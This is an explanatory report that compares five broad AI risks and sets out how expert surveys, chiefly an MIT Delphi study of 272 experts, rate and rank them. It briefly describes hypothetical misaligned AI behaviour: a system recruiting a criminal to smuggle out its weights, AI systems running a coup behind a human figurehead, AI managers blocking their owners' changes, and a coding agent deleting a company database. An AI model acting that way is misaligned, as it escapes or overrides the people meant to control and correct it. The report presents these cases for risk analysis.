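# Which AI risks experts find most worrying: misuse, power concentration, societal bias, automated capitalism and AI takeover compared

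## The five risks and what it means to rank them

Researchers who study AI risk examine how artificial intelligence could harm people, how badly, and what anyone could do about it. The harms they study range from voice-cloning fraud to human extinction, and have little in common apart from the technology. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of risk from a list compiled at MIT. Five broad worries come up often in arguments over priorities: misuse, power concentration, societal bias, automated capitalism and AI takeover.

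Experts disagree about how to rank the five risks. Some of the disagreement is about what will happen, which nobody knows yet, but much of it comes from using the same words differently. Two people can mean different things by "misuse" and, even more so, by "worrying".

### The five risks

*Misuse* happens when a person or group deliberately uses AI to harm others, and the AI does what they ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, documents that scammers already clone the voices of family members to trick people into sending money (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A terrorist designing a pathogen with AI would also be misuse, so the risk varies enormously in severity.

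*Power concentration* means that a small group of people gains lasting power over others by controlling AI. It can begin with good intentions. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes a scenario in which regulation restricts advanced AI to a few trusted parties for safety, and they then use it to suppress dissent. In the extreme form, *human takeover*, a few people use AI to seize control of a state or the world.

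*Societal bias* is the risk that AI systems reproduce or spread unfair treatment of groups of people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale AI risks and illustrates them with invented stories. In one, a free algorithm predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past convicts stop getting jobs, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the new arrests feed back into its predictions.

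In *automated capitalism*, AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions in a competitive economy, which then stops serving people even though nobody planned that. In "the production web", another of Critch and Russell's stories, managers adopt software that runs their companies better than they can, and companies that keep human workers go out of business. The surviving automated companies trade more and more with one another, until their activity depletes the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same pressure on managers, who come to see handing decisions to AI as inevitable because a firm that refuses falls behind at once. These economic changes are part of a wider worry, gradual disempowerment, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends to culture.

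In an *AI takeover*, AI systems gain control that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans. The cause is usually suspected to be *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives an example that could be a first step, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A copy could then run outside its developer's control.

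Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into three broader groups. These are malicious use, where people deliberately cause harm with AI; malfunctions, where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways; and systemic risks, which arise from widespread use across society and the economy. A risk may fall into more than one group. Misuse matches the first group, AI takeover falls under malfunctions (they call it "loss of control"), and automated capitalism is closest to the systemic risks. Power concentration has no section of its own. The 2025 edition included bias, but the 2026 edition dropped it when the editors narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues also warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, so the removal of bias should not be read as a judgment of how much it matters.

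### Three questions that separate them

Discussions of AI risk long divided it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that some harms fit neither category, and gave the example of the railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such risks structural because changing any one person's behaviour would have done little to reduce the danger.

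The five risks differ in whether a person intends the harm, whether the AI does what its operator wants, and who is in control afterwards.

| Risk | Does a person intend the harm? | Does the AI do what its operator wants? | Who holds control afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Usually whoever held it before |
| Power concentration | Often, but not always | Yes | A few people |
| Societal bias | Usually not | Mostly: it does its task, but unfairly | Whoever held it before |
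| Automated capitalism | No | Yes, taking each system by itself | Nobody in particular |
| AI takeover | No | No | AI systems |

Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. Critch and Russell distinguish harm that the makers of an AI system intend from what they call willful indifference, where a company foresees harm as a side effect of pursuing profit and lets it happen. The table counts indifference as a "no" for intent, though the company still bears some blame. An employer who keeps using a hiring tool after seeing good evidence that it discriminates is a borderline case.

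An AI that does what its operator wants can still be dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that generally intelligent AI would be catastrophically dangerous if misaligned, and that if aligned it would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Researchers also define misuse differently. Shah and colleagues define it as use against the intent of the *developer*. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes every existential catastrophe that follows mainly from human decisions, including great-power war and worldwide totalitarianism. A misuse score based on Martin's definition would therefore include much of what other researchers classify as power concentration, and any comparison of scores for the two risks should account for this overlap.

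*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the literature for rarely defining control. The paper proposes that control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it, so "nobody in particular" is a possible answer to the question of who has control.

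### Two borderline cases

Suppose a general uses drones and armed robots that obey him perfectly to seize the capital, and he and his circle hold control afterwards. The coup is misuse because he deliberately uses AI to do harm, and it is also power concentration because it leaves a small group in control. Anyone who ranks the two risks has to assign the coup to one of them or count it twice. It belongs with power concentration, as a human takeover, because lasting control over others is what distinguishes a coup from a fraud or a bombing.

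AI changes the general's prospects. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that introduces a longer report on the subject, points out that even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, and that machines built to obey one person could replace them.

A comment under the post describes a variant in which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep the human leader in place for now because this is convenient in international politics. He believes that he is in charge. The second answer in the table then changes to "no" and the third to "AI systems", which makes this an AI takeover, although observers might not be able to tell the two cases apart on the day of the coup.

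A profitable company could have AI make every decision while human shareholders collect the dividends. Nobody in this case intends any harm, and the AI does what its owners want, which is to make money. It is harder to say who controls the company. The shareholders formally do, but in the production-web story even worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

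Chin and colleagues' definition suggests asking whether the shareholders could set a different goal, such as leaving a region's groundwater alone, and actually get it. If they could, the company is under human control, and the worry is how few those humans are and how much of the economy they own. If they could not because any company that held back would lose its business to rivals, the risk is automated capitalism. If they could not because the AI managers blocked the change and the owners had no way to remove them, it would be a small AI takeover. The danger in automated capitalism comes from an economy full of such companies, though a single one need not threaten anyone.

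### What "most worrying" can mean

An expert who calls one risk the most worrying could have at least seven criteria in mind. The two most familiar are *probability*, the chance that the harm happens within a stated period, and *severity*, how bad it is if it does. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, which advises ranking risks by the two together:

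expected harm = probability × severity

The hard part of multiplying likelihood by severity is finding a unit for severity. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. The problem is greatest for societal bias and power concentration, because much of the harm they cause is neither death nor financial loss.

*Irreversibility* is about whether people could recover. Critch and Russell recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. The opposite extreme is *lock-in*, a state of affairs that can no longer be changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and well off but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation goes. The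 loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining that influence, and merely handing tasks to AI does not meet this condition. A permanent loss of this kind counts as an *existential risk*, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The *time horizon* is the period the question covers. Saeri and colleagues chose five years, which is short enough for experts to draw on visible trends but long enough for AI capabilities to improve sharply. With a short horizon, experts tend to rank harms that have already begun higher.

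*Strength of evidence* concerns how much to trust the other numbers. Bengio and colleagues report robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity risks, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Estimates of those future risks are therefore less certain, but the risks may still be large. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

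The remaining two criteria help decide where to put the next hour or dollar. *Tractability* is how far extra effort would reduce the risk, and *neglectedness* is how little effort it gets already. *AI-enabled coups* relies on neglectedness when it calls coups "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability, and they note that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may need a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

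A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Risk A is a harm of a kind that already happens. Risk B requires AI much more capable than today's, so its probability starts tiny and grows. Each risk can happen only once.

| Criterion | Risk A | Risk B | More worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 5 years | 50% | 0.01% | A |
| Severity (deaths if it happens) | 20,000 | 50 million | B |
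| Expected deaths over 5 years | 10,000 | 5,000 | A |
| Expected deaths over 30 years (probabilities 90% and 2%) | 18,000 | 1,000,000 | B |
| Irreversibility | Recovery within a decade | No recovery | B |
| Strength of evidence | Hundreds of recorded incidents | Theory and laboratory studies | A |
| Tractability (share of the risk that $100 million more would remove) | 20% | 1% | A |
| Neglectedness (people already working on it) | 20,000 | 300 | B |

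The two rows of expected deaths use the same formula and severities, but the order of the risks flips when the horizon changes from 5 years to 30. The tractability ranking also depends on how it is measured. The extra $100 million removes a far larger share of Risk A than of Risk B, but over 30 years it prevents 3,600 expected deaths from Risk A and 10,000 from Risk B, even though it removes only one per cent of Risk B.

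Real rankings also change with the measure used. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could name any three risks as top concerns. Martin scores plausibility and severity separately. "Decay", a slow weakening of society by AI, gets high plausibility and moderate-to-low severity, while stable worldwide totalitarianism gets nearly the reverse. War ranks as the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Martin says these scores rest on first intuitions, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence for the order.

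### Who counts as an expert

No one has experienced human extinction or a worldwide AI takeover, so "expert" has a looser meaning here than in a field like bridge engineering. Saeri and colleagues accepted survey participants who had at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk.

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems and know best what the systems can do, but their expertise does not cover how an election or a labour market would respond. Safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, and many presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Policy specialists work on laws and institutions. Forecasters have a record of accurate predictions on other questions but may know much less about AI.

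A person's background affects which risks they can recognize. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse looked for lessons from fields such as biotechnology, whose discoveries can also serve as weapons, while people concerned with accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Structural risks required expertise from social scientists and historians, who had been slow to take an interest. A panel without social scientists and historians may well underrate automated capitalism because no one on it studies how economies change.

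Respondents' backgrounds also affect the numbers. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel as risk specialists without a forecasting record, and cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. They also concede that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who do not.

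## How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 particular AI risks, whereas in most surveys, AI experts rate how dangerous AI is as a whole. The researchers, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in Australia, published the survey in June 2026. The ratings can be used to rank the five broad risks only indirectly, because the list has no entry for AI takeover or automated capitalism.

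### How the survey worked

The researchers ran a *Delphi study*, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons given, and in November they repeated the process. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Repeating the questions helps clear up disagreements caused by misread definitions.

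The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only two were from Africa. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies that build the most advanced AI. The panel also included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial firms, according to the study's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

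The survey used an existing list of 24 risks from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which sorted the contents of earlier risk lists into categories. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 sources.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed between 2025 and 2030. Fifteen points on "catastrophic" meant the expert saw a 15% chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, has published the full scale. It covers ten areas of harm, four of which matter most for comparing the five risks.

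| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
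| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

When a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk that kills nobody but costs $100 billion therefore counts as a catastrophe in this survey.

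Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that governments and organisations keep their current practices and add no new safeguards. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

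### Where the five risks appear in the list

| Broad risk | Closest entries in the MIT list |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation and influence; fraud and scams |
| Power concentration | Power centralization |
| Societal bias | Discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
| Automated capitalism | Inequality and unemployment; competitive dynamics; loss of human agency; multi-agent risks |
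| AI takeover | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities |

Misuse and societal bias correspond closely to risks on the list. All three misuse entries describe people using AI to harm or exploit others, although the weapons entry ranges from lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools to national programmes for autonomous weapons. The bias entries cover AI that treats groups unfairly and AI that works less well for some groups than for others.

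Power centralization matches power concentration less closely than its name suggests. Experts were shown a definition about power and resources gathering in certain groups, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". It did not mention anyone seizing a state, so their ratings should not be read as the probability of a coup. Their written reasons show that they read the definition broadly. One pointed out that the ten largest companies now make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another expected dominant firms to force AI start-ups into distressed sales. A third imagined three AI corporations selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

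AI takeover falls under two of the 24 risks. "AI misalignment" means much the same in the study as in this report, with power-seeking as one possible result. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the ability of AI systems to do things such as deceive people, develop weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from malicious people, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Misalignment is therefore the closer stand-in for takeover, though it also includes much smaller events, such as one expert's example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database.

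No single risk on the list matches automated capitalism well. The entry on inequality and unemployment covers lost and worsened jobs, but people could lose their jobs while other people still ran the economy. The entry on competitive dynamics covers companies and states racing to develop and release AI, not automated firms competing to sell steel or insurance. Loss of human agency comes closer, since it includes people handing key decisions to AI. Multi-agent risks arise when many AI systems interact. One expert connected these last two risks, fearing that people would lose track of millions of AI agents while depending on them too much to switch them off, which is nearly the production-web story.

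Competitive dynamics is also a different kind of risk from most others on the list. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushes out an unsafe model and somebody uses it to build a weapon, an expert could count the result under both competitive dynamics and weapons.

### The chance of catastrophe by 2030

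The table gives the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, as the scale defines it, for the entries closest to the five risks. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Entry in the MIT list | Broad risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI takeover and misuse | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
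| Power centralization | Power concentration | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | AI takeover | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Automated capitalism, in part | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Automated capitalism, in part | 11% or more | 11% |
| Discrimination | Societal bias | 5% or more | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies 17% under business as usual. With mitigations, every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. Discrimination was not one of the five, so its chance with mitigations is known only to be between 5% and 10%. The same range applies to loss of human agency and multi-agent risks. Inequality has an 11% chance with mitigations, and its chance under business as usual should be at least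 as high.

Misuse and power concentration rank near the top, and takeover, using misalignment as the measure, is close behind. With mitigations, bias ranks below misuse and power concentration but could be level with misalignment. The order at the top is much less certain than the decimals make it look, because the interval for power centralization includes the averages for both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The intervals cover only how much the average might shift with a different set of similar experts, not the possibility that the whole field is wrong. Forecasters have given far lower estimates, though for a stricter definition of catastrophe.

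An average can also hide disagreement. The average estimate for the chance of catastrophe from power centralization would be 18% if every expert said 18%, but also if a third said 50% and the rest said 2%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and name misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization among the risks with more disagreement. They attribute this to a lack of past cases to learn from.

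The study's headline list of the "most severe" risks uses another measure, the expected severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, in which *p* is the probability of each level:

expected severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all score 3.49 out of 5. Power centralization scores 3.47, and false information, where AI misleads people without anyone intending it, scores 3.44. These scores are almost useless for ranking the risks because the formula treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, even though the first can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths and the second means some worse injuries. One fairness expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance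 of catastrophe. That answer scores 3.3, not far below the average for dangerous capabilities, even though the panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above one in five.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining these figures because the categories overlap. A single engineered pandemic could count at once under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping categories.

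### How much mitigation would help

Experts expected mitigations to help with every risk, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 58% for competitive dynamics, 47% for misalignment, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for power centralization. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and technical fixes do little to change that.

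The gap between 39% and 47% is only weak evidence that power concentration is harder to reduce than takeover, because it is small for figures based on rounded numbers and experts had to imagine the mitigations for themselves. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations in one sentence, and admit that different experts may have had different policies in mind. The experts' written reasons suggest that they did. An expert on misalignment assumed measures that slow AI progress and force laboratories to improve their security. An expert on power centralization assumed "small scale pragmatic tinkering" and thought that only regulation on an unprecedented scale would work. If other experts made similar assumptions, part of the gap arose because those rating misalignment assumed stronger policies.

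The experts expected mitigations to reduce environmental harm, from data centres and the making of AI hardware, less than any of these risks. The trade news site PPC Land reports a 17% chance of catastrophe from it under business as usual, about the same as for misalignment, and 12% with mitigations, level with weapons and dangerous capabilities. A comparison of only five risks leaves out environmental harm, although this panel rated it as high as almost any other risk.

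### What worried the experts most

The survey also asked everyone to pick, from the whole list, up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years.

| Risk | Share of experts who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

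("Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.)

If experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of lists (3 in 24). The leading concern appeared on about twice that share, but nearly three quarters of the experts left it out. If five experts had picked power centralization instead of weapons, the two risks would have swapped ranks. PPC Land reports 18% for misalignment, but that figure needs some caution because the same article wrongly gives the top score to fraud.

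The results don't seem to reflect experts voting for their own subjects. Governance failure did not make the top five, although 57% of the panel claimed expertise in it, compared with 31% for weapons and cyberattacks and 29% for power centralization. Weapons and power centralization ranked high on both measures, which is probably the study's most reliable result for comparing the five risks.

The way the list divides up the risks had a larger effect. An expert worried about misuse in general could choose among three entries, while one worried about power concentration had one obvious choice. The share who picked weapons or disinformation is between 26.8%, if everyone who picked disinformation also picked weapons, and 48.9%, if nobody picked both. Merging the misuse entries could therefore give misuse a wide lead. Votes from experts worried about automated capitalism could be split among at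 least four entries, none of which reached the top five. Many experts could therefore be worried about automated capitalism even though each of those entries scored low.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also judged AI users and the affected public to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, and agreed closely that users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people most vulnerable to the risks are therefore mostly not the ones who could prevent the harm. A developer that spends more on safety also bears the cost while its competitors share the benefit.

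Among 14 economic sectors, experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed overall. They also rated health care as highly exposed to discrimination. One expert objected to holding developers responsible for bias, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that a manufacturer held responsible for stabbings would make only blunt knives.

### What the threshold does to the ranking

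This survey treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot tests because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Several experts wrote of losses of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and said that scams and cyberattacks involving AI had already passed the higher threshold for a catastrophe. Another expert calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would also meet it if they lost their jobs for a year, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

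The low financial threshold raises the ratings of risks that cause financial losses, such as cybercrime and unemployment. The scale also stops too early to distinguish the most severe risks. It puts human extinction in the same level as a million deaths, so an expert could not rate a permanent AI takeover as worse than a year of high unemployment among software engineers. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in", which the scale also puts in that level, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

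The other columns make it harder for power concentration and bias to count as "catastrophic". An authoritarian takeover of one country is only "severe", and so are apartheid-like conditions. To reach "catastrophic" in their own columns, power concentration has to end democracy worldwide or lock in authoritarian rule, and bias has to become systemic oppression across the globe. Both can also qualify through deaths or financial damage. One expert thought it would be very hard to keep the damage from discriminatory AI in recruitment, insurance and lending under $20 billion a year, while another saw no chance of catastrophe. The two may have expected similar harms but judged them by different columns.

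It is also unclear from the scale what the harm should be compared with. One expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. The expert asked whether the deaths should count in full or only in comparison with that alternative. Vasco Grilo raised a similar problem in a comment under Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the study. If the estimates would hardly change when people considered all causes of harm instead of only AI, then AI might just be present when things go wrong, without adding much risk.

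These problems weaken one of the boldest claims Saeri and colleagues make, that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. MIT Sloan quotes co-author Neil Thompson comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. A 10% chance of a million deaths would certainly be intolerable in those industries, but the survey's 10% also includes lost wages and stolen money, and the ratings don't show how much of it is deaths.

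### Who gave the ratings, and over what period

Experts rated only the risks in their own fields, so the ratings for different risks come from partly different groups. Eighty experts claimed knowledge of power centralization, 84 of weapons and cyberattacks, 100 of discrimination and 125 of misalignment. If the specialists in every field overstated the risks in it equally, the ranking would stay the same, but the survey had no way to check whether they did. The question about top concerns avoids this problem, though its results include many votes from people who know little about the risks they are judging.

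The way the experts were recruited may have raised all their ratings. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 therefore came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the analysis.

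The survey covers only the period to 2030, which matters most for AI takeover. Someone who gives takeover a 30% chance but is sure it won't happen before 2035 should give it no points. One expert on misalignment expected the next five years to bring many narrow systems that pursue goals such as profit or user engagement and cause smaller kinds of damage, rather than a single superintelligent system. Another expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a misaligned system to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Both gave their final answers by November 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

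## Why other groups of experts give a different order

The experts in the Delphi study most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, with power centralization second. Among other groups, AI researchers as a whole rarely name AI takeover as their worst worry, leaders in AI safety want more work on human takeover, and American foreign policy specialists worry about jobs and democracy. These answers conflict less than they appear to, because hardly any two surveys used the same question.

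### AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents what its University College London team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Only 11% of the respondents worked in the UK. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted these answers into 51 categories, putting some in two or three.

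Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this finding as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

They use "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use, and put deliberate harm under "malicious use". The distinction is blurry, since their sample answer for misuse is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. Karanam, the survey's main coder, admits in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific use, so it is often unclear from their answers whether the harm is intentional.

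Like the Delphi results, the 3% figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. The table groups their categories under the five risks. Because answers could overlap, each range runs from the largest category in a group to the sum of all the categories in that group.

| Broad risk | Categories in the survey | Possible share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use, misinformation, manipulation, fraud | 10.6–22.2% |
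| Automated capitalism | Impact on jobs, inequality, disempowerment | 7.1–11.9% |
| AI takeover | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI | 4.0–9.4% |
| Power concentration | Power concentration, tech companies | 3.9–6.0% |
| Societal bias | Bias | 4.5% |

Misuse very probably comes first, although some of the answers about misinformation may concern AI that misleads people by accident. AI takeover could be well ahead of power concentration and bias, or level with them. Karanam agrees that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because more respondents worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. But not all of those worries are about takeover. One respondent in that category feared that people would use AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shared their interests.

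*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About half of them (1,345) judged how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The figures show how many answered "substantial" or "extreme".

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
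|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

Biased AI systems that worsen injustice were also on the list but missed the top five. Here authoritarian control, a form of power concentration, ties with one of the most serious kinds of misuse, whereas hardly anyone in the London survey named power concentration. The same person could give both results, because respondents here could call all 11 scenarios extremely concerning, while those in London could name only one worst worry.

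### Forecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) brings together AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its members estimate the probability of defined events, and between 19 May and 10 June 2026 they did so for a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

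| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the 1% forecast for 2030 is far below the 17% to 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave to a catastrophe from misalignment, weapons or dangerous capabilities. Much of the gap comes from how catastrophe is defined. The 1% forecast uses a threshold of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study used a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

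Another LEAP question used a threshold closer to the Delphi study's. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the general public 35%. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert figures gives roughly 15% by 2031, which is not far from the Delphi figures. The comparison is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median forecast. The Delphi panel still looks more worried, since each of its figures covers a single risk and a much higher death toll.

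The LEAP forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from people deliberately weaponizing AI or from transport accidents. Infrastructure errors are therefore among the most often expected causes, but they fall outside the five risks, because a faulty AI system that shuts down a power grid has not been misused and has not taken control of anything.

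For misuse on a smaller scale, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid.

The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian, a question related to power concentration. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, puts two of them, China and Russia, in that category. When the question assumed nothing about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. That is five times the chance the experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario, so power concentration ranks higher if risks are ordered by probability. But the two events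 differ hugely in severity, and a country can become authoritarian without its rulers owing their power to AI, or later become a democracy again.

### AI safety specialists

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how it had happened. The 75 who replied divided their probabilities among five scenarios and an "other" option. None of the five scenarios stood out, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%. Respondents disagreed sharply, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them.

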